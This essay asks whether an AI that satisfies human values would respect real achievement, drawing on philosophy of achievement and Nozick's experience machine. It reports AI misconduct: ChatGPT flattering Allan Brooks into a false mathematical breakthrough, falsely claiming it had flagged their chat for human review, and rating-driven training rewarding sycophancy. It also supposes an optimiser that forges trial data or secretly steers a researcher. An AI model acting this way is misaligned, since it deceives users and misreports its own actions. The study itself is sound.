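# Would an AI that satisfies human values respect real achievement?

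## What satisfying a value could mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part (how to get a system to act reliably on some set of values) and a normative part (which values those should be). People commonly worry about systems that do things nobody wanted, but a system that delivers what people asked for raises a different question.

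People say they want cures for diseases and a landing on Mars. They may also care that these things really happen, that humans bring them about, and that the attempt could have failed. A sufficiently powerful AI could provide the results without human involvement or a chance of failure, or provide only the appearance of them. Philosophers discuss most of what would be missing as "achievement". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan found very little published work connecting the value of achievement to alignment.

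Suppose a medical researcher says "I want this disease cured," and an AI sets out to satisfy her. Suppose the AI is an optimiser, meaning that it chooses whichever action scores highest on an objective that its builders gave it or that it has learned. Its choice will depend on what counts as "satisfying her" in that objective, and the phrase could mean at least four things.

### Four objectives

The easiest kind of satisfaction to measure is the kind she reports, in a rating or a thank-you note. Psychologists who study happiness rely on similar evidence from self-reports and daily questionnaires. But she might give a high rating out of politeness or because she was asked at a good moment, and an AI that counts only ratings will tend to learn when to ask for them.

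Her report is a proxy for her felt satisfaction, meaning her pleasure or contentment, regardless of what has happened in the world. A proxy is something we measure or pursue in place of what we care about, and one can increase without the other. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent went in circles, ran up a high score and never finished the race.

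Her stated preference is what she says she wants. She talks about the disease but doesn't specify who should cure it, how, or how soon. Gabriel uses the story of King Midas to warn against following instructions too literally, and a sensible AI would fill in much of what she left out, such as that the patients should survive the treatment. It is harder to say whether it should also fill in "by us".

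Satisfying a value could also mean satisfying her informed preference, which is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. This preference can be about anything in the world that she cares about, including who does the work.

### Feeling satisfied and getting what one values

The researcher's reports and feelings are facts about her, while her stated and informed preferences are about the world. This difference is easy to miss because the word "satisfaction" covers both. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes the standard theory of desire, on which a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of someone who wants to write a great novel, which is a different desire from wanting the experience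 of writing one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which a person's desire is satisfied without the person knowing it. You meet a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing. Parfit thought it implausible that this makes your life go better, and many philosophers agree with him. But that doubt is about your welfare. Your value was still satisfied, because a value is satisfied when the world is the way a person cares about its being, whether or not the person knows or feels it.

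An AI that promotes welfare can therefore act differently from one that satisfies values. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defended a theory on which welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants, and each such belief adds to welfare in proportion to the intensity of the desire. On this theory, a researcher who wrongly believes she has found a cure is as well off as one whose cure is real, for as long as the belief lasts. An AI that aimed only at her welfare in this sense would have no reason to prefer the real cure unless it expected her to find out. If it aimed to satisfy her value instead, it would have a reason even if she never found out, because she wants people to stop having the disease.

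### The trouble with informed preferences

Of the four objectives, the informed preference can include the most of what she cares about, but it is also the hardest to define. Philosophers usually define it as what a person would desire if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. This is a problem for a scientist, because a researcher who knew all the facts would already know the cure and have no discovery left to want. Heathwood describes a fix that philosophers devised for other reasons, the ideal advisor theory. On this theory, the informed preference is what the fully informed version of a person would want for her actual, uninformed self. The answer here depends on the advisor, who might want the AI to hand over the cure at once because people are dying, or might want it to leave her uninformed self at the bench for another year.

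She may not have one answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The researcher may want to go home tonight, want the next assay to work, think of herself as the person who will solve this, and value an end to the suffering. They also argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. So "Would you mind if the AI finished this?" and "Should patients wait while you finish this?" might well draw different answers from her. An AI that works beside her for years could also shape the preferences it then satisfies. Partly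 for such reasons, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as proxies for values and rejects them as targets in themselves.

### What makes a result an achievement

If the researcher does care about more than the disease being gone, we need to explain what else matters to them. The usual starting point is the philosopher Gwen Bradford's *Achievement*. On her account, an achievement has a process that culminates in a product. An acorn growing into an oak has that too, so she adds that the process must be difficult and that the person must bring about the product competently.

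Difficulty explains why climbing Everest is an achievement and riding to the top in a helicopter is not. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying shoelaces is easy for most adults but may be an achievement for someone with one arm. An achievement need not produce anything valuable. A record marathon is a great achievement even though crossing a finish line does nobody much good. Tasioulas (2024) disagrees in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* and defines achievement as requiring a worthwhile end. This dispute makes no difference for a cure, but it might for a game of chess. Bradford's *Failure* lists curing cancer and landing a spacecraft on Mars alongside baking a soufflé and organizing the pantry.

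The competence condition excludes flukes. Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf. He swings wildly, facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one, because he doesn't understand what he is doing. An achievement can still involve plenty of luck, as the development of penicillin did. In the more detailed version that von Kriegstein (2016) gives in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, a person causes a product competently when she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause it. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and the threshold depends on the activity, so building a robot takes more understanding than tying a shoe.

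Four parts come out of this that an AI could supply or remove separately.

Satisfying a value could mean bringing about a real outcome, such as the disease being gone, whoever produced it. Bradford's "product" is looser. She holds that a difficult and competent process can be an achievement even when the person misses her goal. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) requires success, and allows someone who fails gloriously only related achievements, such as a personal best in a lost race. Either way, ten years of excellent failed experiments would not give the researcher what she asked for.

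Another is authorship, the degree to which an outcome is due to a person's own competent effort. Since competence comes in degrees, authorship does too.

Difficulty is a separate part of achievement, and philosophers dispute what it consists in. Bradford thinks it consists in intense effort. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that on this view, if an amateur footballer tries as hard as Lionel Messi, their performances are equally difficult. He proposes a second kind of difficulty, a low probability of success that does not depend on who in particular is trying.

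That proposal comes close to including the last part, a real possibility of failure. This means that the attempt could actually have failed, not just that it seemed as if it could. Bradford does not require this. Carrying a thousand buckets of water up a hill takes great effort, but a strong person may be certain to manage it. Von Kriegstein's measure does not guarantee it either, because a particular person may be certain to succeed today at a task where nearly everybody would fail. People may still care whether failure was possible. It needs a separate place on the list because an AI could remove that possibility without reducing the effort.

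### Four cures

In the faked cure, the AI forges the trial data and the news coverage, so the researcher believes she has beaten a disease that is still killing people out of her sight. In the delivered cure, the AI finds a treatment and tells her that it did.

In the steered cure, the AI already has the treatment but doesn't tell the researcher. It moves one paper to the top of her reading list, puts the right compound in a screening batch, and nudges her back whenever she takes a wrong turn. She works nights for three years and finds the treatment, but her success was guaranteed from the start. In the discovered cure, she finds it without being steered, and she could have failed.

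The table shows which versions each objective scores differently. Within a column, versions with the same letter get the same score. The letters do not rank the versions.

| Version | What is true | Report | Felt satisfaction | Stated preference | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | Disease remains; she believes she cured it | A | A | A | A |
| Delivered | Disease gone; the AI did the work, and she knows it | B | B | B | B |
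| Steered | Disease gone; she worked hard but could not have failed | A | A | B | C |
| Discovered | Disease gone; her own work, which could have failed | A | A | B | D |

The columns for report and felt satisfaction match because she believes the same story in the faked, steered and discovered versions. Only the delivered cure can feel different, because she knows that someone else found it. She might be just as overjoyed, and then it would feel the same too. But if knowing reduces her joy, an AI that maximises her felt satisfaction has a reason to lie to her, and if forging data is easier than curing a disease, it has no reason to cure anything.

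Her stated preference rules out only the faked cure. Requiring the AI to cure the disease and also leave her as happy as possible rules out the delivered cure too. This combined objective still ranks the steered and discovered cures equally, because the disease is gone and she feels the same in both.

Only the informed preference can separate those two, and only if she has a preference between them. Perhaps, on reflection, she would say that she never cared about anything except the patients. Then the delivered, steered and discovered cures score the same, and the last column matches the one for her stated preference. The AI can't settle the matter by asking her afterwards how she feels about the steering, because that would reveal the secret. It would have to ask in advance or work out what she would say.

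Bradford's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the steered cure is an achievement, either. The work was difficult, if difficulty is effort. The researcher also has many justified true beliefs about the chemistry and why the treatment works. But she has no idea why the right paper and compound reached her when they did. If the AI nudged her once, she probably still meets the competence requirement, but if it planted every clue, she doesn't understand a large part of the causal chain and starts to resemble Charlie, with the AI as the bird. Karlan prefers an account of competence based on a person's capacities and dispositions. The researcher might fare better on that account, because her skill at the bench was real.

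### Two separate questions

Whether an AI that satisfies human values would respect achievement depends on two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether authorship, difficulty and the possibility of failure are valuable, or valuable enough to weigh against a faster cure. The second is whether an optimiser would detect that people value these things. On the first question, Bradford argues that achievement is valuable because it involves exercising will and reason, but others reject this argument.

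A yes to either question does not imply a yes to the other. An AI might learn that scientists badly want to make discoveries themselves, and the wish might be mostly vanity. Gabriel makes the general point that no amount of data about what people choose or believe can establish what an AI ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Authorship might also matter a great deal but barely show up in the evidence. The researcher did not mention it in her one sentence, and her years in the lab are as consistent with wanting the disease gone as with wanting to be the one who ends it.

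An AI could also notice what she values without acting to fulfill it. If its objective is her felt satisfaction, it could understand that she wants a real cure and wants it to be her own, and use that understanding to work out what the forged trial data must show to convince her.

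## A pill for the joy of discovery, and the experience machine

The faked cure leaves the researcher delighted and the patients ill. People argued about similar cases long before any AI could stage one. *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recounts a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had just given a talk predicting that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He was surprised that Stock found this attitude surprising.

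Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about what the pill could do. Stock thought this settled the matter, but Yudkowsky thought the full value of a scientific discovery requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The pill provides only the joy. Yudkowsky thinks the joy matters too, so a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever sees them, has no value to him as an end.

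Neither of them said what the pill would do to a person's beliefs. It might make the taker feel wonderful even though she knows she has discovered nothing. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* doubted that this could work, because the taker would look for the accomplishment and find none. If the commenter is right, a pill for the joy of discovery must also make the taker falsely believe she has discovered something.

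People seem to treat an experience machine differently from a pill that gives pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2018 study in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered some participants a machine that simulates a pleasant life and others a pill that provides pleasant experiences. Only 29% favoured the machine, but 53% favoured the pill. The encyclopedia warns against comparing these figures directly, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive of the world. A majority accepted pleasure that didn't fit their circumstances, but this doesn't show that a majority would accept a false belief about what they had done. Some chatbots have already given people such beliefs by telling them they had made a breakthrough.

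### Nozick's machine

The machine in that study comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), he imagined a machine that neuropsychologists could use to give you any experience you wanted, such as finishing a great novel or getting to know a new friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached. You could choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while in the tank you would believe everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

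Nozick expected people to refuse to use the machine, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there would be no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the tank was courageous or kind. Finally, the machine would limit them to a reality that people had made, with no contact with anything deeper.

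Nozick then imagined two more machines to fix what was missing from the first. A "transformation machine" would turn you into the sort of person you'd like to be, but he was sure that people would still not want to enter the tank afterwards. A "result machine" would produce in the world any result that you would have produced, so the novel would exist and people could read it. He didn't discuss this one further, but he said that what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us."

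In a second version, from 1989, plugging in lasts for the rest of your life, trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machine, and you forget having entered it. Nozick also added a case without a machine, in which your child grows up to be proud of their art, but the critics and friends who praise it are only pretending and laugh about it in private. The child never finds out. Few parents would call this a wonderful life, although it feels like one to the child. Nozick's explanation is that the deceived person wants the art to be good, not just to take pleasure in having made good art. They take pleasure because they think it is good.

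### The argument in steps

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for them. The simplest argument is that reasonable people would plug in if hedonism were true, and they wouldn't, so it is false. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out this argument and a more careful one, which relies on an inference to the best explanation. The careful one goes roughly like this:

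1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Most reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to them for its own sake.
4. If something matters for its own sake to most reasonable people, the best explanation is that it is valuable.
5. So something besides experience is valuable.

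The simple argument fails because people can be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a person who doesn't care about wealth is making a mistake. Step 4 of the careful argument deals with this problem, but a hedonist can still reject that step.

An AI that aims to satisfy people's values doesn't need step 4, though, because steps 1 to 3 already imply that people care about something the machine doesn't give them. Whether they are right to care is a separate question, about what is valuable. For such an AI, the important objections are therefore those to step 2 or step 3.

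### What people choose

For more than thirty years philosophers mostly took step 2 for granted. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published a test that reversed Nozick's question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a visitor telling them that they have spent their whole lives in an experience machine. They can return to reality or stay. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, those who stay will lose all memory of the conversation. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

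Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. One was Nozick's original. In another, a stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to people recruited online.

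In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later asked American adults whether they themselves should enter a machine permanently. Some also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could not be reached.

| Study | People asked | The choice | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay in the machine; real life unknown | 46% |
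| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | About 80 students | Boris; the machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 adults online | Boris; both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 adults online | Enter a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 adults online | Enter a machine; family and friends already gone | 68% |

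De Brigard's groups were small, and the gap between 46% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality when they imagined already being connected, but that figure comes from the prison group alone. In the other two groups, about half chose reality.

Step 2 holds in a weaker form. Most people turn the machine down when offered it in the ordinary way, but the majority ranges from 58% to 84%, less than the near-consensus philosophers assumed. People seem more united when asked about plugging in everyone. In 2021 the philosopher K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future that we should want to bring about.

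### Status quo bias

De Brigard explained his results by proposing that people prefer the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias". *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes some of the evidence for it. Experimenters rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Only about 10% did, though with random rewards one would expect many more to have received the item they liked less. In another study, electricity customers mostly preferred to keep the supply they had, whether it was reliable and expensive or cheaper and less reliable.

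If this bias explains the refusals, it undermines step 3, because people would be refusing the machine for being new rather than unreal. It certainly explains some of them. Between Nozick's wording and the Boris story, the share favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the scenario, 12 to having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to telling them that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine.

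Yet the bias can't easily explain everything. If people cared only about keeping the life they had, De Brigard's participants should have stayed in the machine about as reliably as other students stayed out of it. Instead, about half of them chose to leave the only life they knew, except when the alternative was prison. Even in the Boris story, 45% thought he should give up a great deal of pleasure to live in reality.

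Those who sent Boris to the machine may have cared about reality too. Rowland argues that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why De Brigard's participants were much keener to avoid prison than Monaco. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) also treats the answers as trade-offs between goods. When Rowland removed the trade-off by making the two lives equally happy, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality.

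Critics object to that result because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would want to say. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Critics also raise the freebie problem, which is that someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, because they lose no pleasure by choosing it and it might be better.

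So we can't tell from Rowland's study how much people care about reality. But even a preference for reality that requires no sacrifice is a problem for an AI that optimises felt satisfaction. Boris's two lives feel equally good, so the AI would score them the same and might pick the machine because it was cheaper to run, even though nearly everyone Rowland asked would have picked reality.

The studies also support another explanation, that people's choices depend more on their friends than on reality or habit. De Brigard's participants would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. In the 2018 survey, the share who would enter rose from 42% to 68% when people imagined that their family and friends had already gone. Step 3 still holds under this explanation, because people who want their actual friends, and not just a convincing experience of them, want something besides experience.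 But it suggests that "reality" is too broad a term for what they want.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still doubts that people value reality itself. He adds risk aversion to his explanation and points to the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. Those users know that the world is simulated, as do the characters who choose to enter a simulation in the story *Friendship is Optimal*, whereas Nozick's tank makes people forget that they are in it.

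### Distrust of the machine

Some people refuse because they don't believe the description, and worry that the machine will break down or be less pleasant than promised. Weijers classed 34% of refusals of Nozick's machine this way. A further 10% seemed to be reactions to details people had imagined or exaggerated, such as the machine being scary, and 9% came from people who thought getting out every two years would be depressing.

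If we exclude all of these refusals, at least 31 of the 66 students who turned down the machine remain, compared with the 13 who accepted it. About 70% of the remaining students still refused, although the reasons people write on a survey form may not be the ones behind their choice. Excluding all of these refusals may also be too strict, because one complaint in the 10% was that the machine is unnatural, and Nozick himself objected to living in a man-made reality.

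Training in philosophy doesn't remove the problem. Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question was about what would be best for the person choosing.

The case of the deceived artist avoids most of this distrust because it involves no machine to plug into or unplug from. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a similar case, in which a businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people judge that he would be better off if his beliefs were true, even if the two lives felt exactly the same.

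Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral judgments distort comparisons like this one. The real life contributes something to the world and the fake one doesn't, so we may rate the real one higher for moral reasons and mistake this for a judgment about what is good for the person living it. This reply could rescue hedonism as a theory of welfare, but it doesn't justify an AI that ignores everything except felt satisfaction, because people's moral concerns are also part of what they value. Similarly, the answer from the philosopher with a husband and son broke the rules of the thought experiment, but it was still evidence of what he or she cared about.

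### Have people mistaken a means for an end?

A hedonist can accept that people care about discovery for its own sake but say that they are confused. A miser first wants money for what it can buy, and ends up wanting money he will never spend. Perhaps scientists likewise pursued discovery because it was pleasant, then forgot that the pleasure was the point. Refusing Stock's pill would then be like the miser's refusal to spend his money.

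In 2000, Matthew Silverstein gave this thought a psychological basis by arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Even if he is right, how a desire formed doesn't settle what it is a desire for. A friendship may begin because two people have fun together, but years later neither would accept an equally fun actor as a replacement for the other. Silverstein's argument also works only if pleasure is the only thing that motivates people. People who knowingly choose a less pleasant life look like counterexamples, and he would have to say that they are unconsciously pursuing pleasure.

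Yudkowsky answers that people can value something both as a means and as an end. The fact that discovery makes scientists happy doesn't show that happiness is their only reason for pursuing it. To reduce every value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision. It wouldn't be enough to show that happiness is a factor in most decisions, or even the most important factor.

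One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that if you keep asking why someone values discovery, the final reason is by definition happiness. But if "happiness" just means a person's final reason, then Yudkowsky is pursuing happiness when he refuses the pill, and the word no longer refers to the feeling that the pill provides.

The miser comparison has more force as a prediction that a scientist who understood where her love of discovery came from, and thought it over, would take the pill. If so, her informed preference would be for felt satisfaction, whatever she says now. Nozick anticipated this reasoning. He suggested that readers who would plug in should check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they had assumed that nothing but experience could matter. A hedonist might reply that revising a first impulse after hearing an argument is part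 of thinking something through.

The experiments don't show what people would want on reflection, because they record quick answers on questionnaires. The philosophers in Löhr's study had presumably thought about such questions for longer, but their answers to different versions of the scenario were only slightly more consistent than other people's. An AI that tried to predict what people would want on reflection should therefore be quite unsure, and would have little justification for giving the pill to people who had refused it.

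### An optimiser of felt satisfaction

An AI that aims to make people feel satisfied would hand out the pill for the same reason it would fake the cure. The pill feels at least as good as the discovery and is presumably easier to provide. Most people choose the real thing when the feelings are equal, and many choose it even when the experience machine feels much better.

Their refusal wouldn't stop an AI that optimises felt satisfaction either. Every experimenter asked the participants what they wanted, but this AI would have no reason to ask unless asking made people happier. Nozick told his readers that a few moments of distress before plugging in were no reason to refuse, since they are nothing beside a lifetime of bliss. He meant to set a distraction aside, but the same comparison would give this AI a reason to plug in someone who was objecting, provided that she forgot about it afterwards.

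An AI that satisfied values would not have to ban the experience machine. In several of the studies, a sizeable minority would enter, and if they understood the offer and still wanted it on reflection, entering would satisfy at least that value. But the AI couldn't treat everyone the same, because the people who refuse want something else.

### Effort and authorship

We can't tell from people's refusal to plug in whether they want achievement, because the machine takes away too many things at once. Someone who plugs in loses the real outcome, her own part in bringing it about, her actual friends, and her chance to help anyone. The medical researcher might refuse only because her patients would stay ill, and be happy to let an AI deliver the cure. The answers about family and friends suggest that some people refuse for reasons unrelated to achievement.

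Yudkowsky also says that he cares whether people reached their situation through their own efforts, and that an "external puppet master" could change how he values an outcome even if nobody ever knew. This view would count against the steered cure, but the pill example doesn't support it. Taking the pill involves no discovery, whether one's own or anyone else's, so somebody could agree with everything Yudkowsky says about the pill and not mind the puppet master.

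Nozick's result machine would be a better test, since it produces a real outcome without the person doing the work to achieve it. None of the experiments used it. The closest comparison is between two wordings of the Boris story, which Weijers mentions in a footnote. In a 2011 version, participants read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations". In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they did, and "didn't really do these things". The share of participants who recommended the machine was 60% with the first wording and 55% with the second. One would expect a drop if people care about really doing things, but with samples of this size the difference could easily be chance. Also, in both versions, whatever Boris accomplished in the machine would exist only there.

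The possibility of failure is even harder to isolate with these cases. Nozick's 1989 machine has an optional random device that selects among experiences the user has chosen in advance. A user could therefore face real uncertainty about whether her imaginary novel would succeed, because the outcome would not be settled when she entered the tank.

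## Chatbots that told users they had made a breakthrough

Chatbots have already convinced people of discoveries they never made, though nobody has built an experience machine. Allan Brooks, a recruiter for construction companies in Cobourg, Ontario, believed for nearly three weeks in May 2025 that he had found a new kind of mathematics. He kept the whole conversation and let others study it, so we can follow how the belief formed and ended.

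### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

According to Anthony Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), the conversation began on 6 May, after Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. That night he asked OpenAI's ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they calculate more digits. He said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark deeply insightful. Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages of his first question, ChatGPT told him that leading physicists and philosophers had barely begun to suspect what he was saying. He asked whether he sounded delusional, since he hadn't even finished high school. ChatGPT said no and added that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

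ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and kept proposing uses for it. The first was the knapsack problem, which is how to pack the most value into a bag of limited capacity. Brooks ran code for this on his laptop without understanding what it did. ChatGPT then moved on to cryptography and told him that the two of them had broken the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On 15 May he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began scanning the school drop-off line for agents. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day in the conversation and barely eating.

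Brooks kept trying to check whether any of it was real. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, and once whether it was stuck in a role-play, and it always reassured him. He sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic. He wrote to cryptographers, one of whom sent him puzzles and then stopped replying. He also asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, but he phrased his questions as if the theory were true, and Gemini answered that if it worked he would be a modern Einstein. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT wrote Brooks a long message arguing that his brother was wrong.

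By 24 May, ChatGPT had claimed to decode a message from deep space, and Brooks was bothered that none of the dozens of researchers he had told about it had answered. That day he opened a new chat with Gemini and this time asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a framework was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery near zero and suggested that ChatGPT was mirroring his excitement. For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

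Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher in the title, read all of it and ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages, on a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages in that stretch and flattered him as unique in 91%.

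Adler found that the pattern continued after the confession. When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no means of doing. Brooks no longer wanted to hear that he was a genius and now wanted to hear that somebody was investigating, so ChatGPT's answers gave him a new false belief.

In the terms used for the four cures, Brooks's breakthrough was faked. Even if the mathematics had been real, his authorship would have been doubtful. He supplied some musings and pressed a button to run code he couldn't read, which makes him much like Bradford's golfer Charlie.

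His behaviour also suggests that he wanted a real breakthrough, not only the feeling of having made one. He felt special when ChatGPT told him he was a genius, but he kept asking whether it was true. His later anger is harder to interpret, because he had been frightened, had embarrassed himself in front of experts and had neglected his children. Even someone who cared only about feelings would resent that. So the case can't settle whether a false achievement is bad for a person in itself, which is why philosophers invent cases like the deceived artist, who never learns the truth.

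### How ratings can reward flattery

Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models in enough detail to show where sycophancy could come from. The model first learns from a large set of good example answers. Then it writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

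Suppose a user submits a proof with a mistake in it. One reply points out the mistake and another praises the proof. A user who can see the mistake once it's pointed out may well prefer the first reply, but one who can't has little to go on except how the replies make him feel, and on average he will rate the praise higher. Training then makes praise a little more likely for bad proofs as well as good ones, because both kinds of praise got a thumbs-up. This can happen even if nobody at the company and none of the users want flattery, as long as the users can't tell whether a proof is right.

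In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, the blogger simonskade works through a toy model of the same process. One part of the system, the "critic", learns to predict how a person will rate a text. It could learn to mark a text down for departing from what the system believes, which would amount to valuing honesty, or for departing from what the *user* believes. The two rules are about equally easy to learn, and they give the same result whenever the user is right. When the user is wrong, an honest answer may get a low rating and a falsehood that nobody catches gets a high one, so the critic tends to learn the second rule, which predicts ratings better.

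Current chatbots have no separate critic, as the same post says, and they start out by imitating human reasoning, which probably helps keep them mostly nice. We can therefore infer from the argument which way ratings push chatbots, but not how far a given chatbot has moved.

In a long conversation, the user's beliefs also change in response to what the chatbot writes. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases together strengthen a false belief, and they reproduced it in simulations. Brooks's conversation looks like this. He suggested an idea, ChatGPT endorsed a grander version, and he believed that version by the time he typed his next message.

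### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update gave user approval more weight by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

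OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

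OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test failed for the same reason as the training. Only a few testers noticed anything wrong, and they were judging the replies by something other than whether they enjoyed them.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That would help in a case like Brooks's, where the user eventually learns the truth and is miserable. But aiming for long-term satisfaction gives no reason to avoid a deception that the user never discovers.

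Withdrawing the update didn't remove the tendency either. By 2 May, ChatGPT was running on the earlier version, which OpenAI described as more balanced. Brooks's conversation began four days later, so unless OpenAI had changed the model again in the meantime, the earlier version told him he had outpaced the physicists.

### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI's story suggests that users reward sycophancy, but it comes from one company and one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models from several companies thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In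 every post they chose, the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones, and half used one that the researchers had adjusted not to be sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covers two of the experiments and reports that participants in both rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

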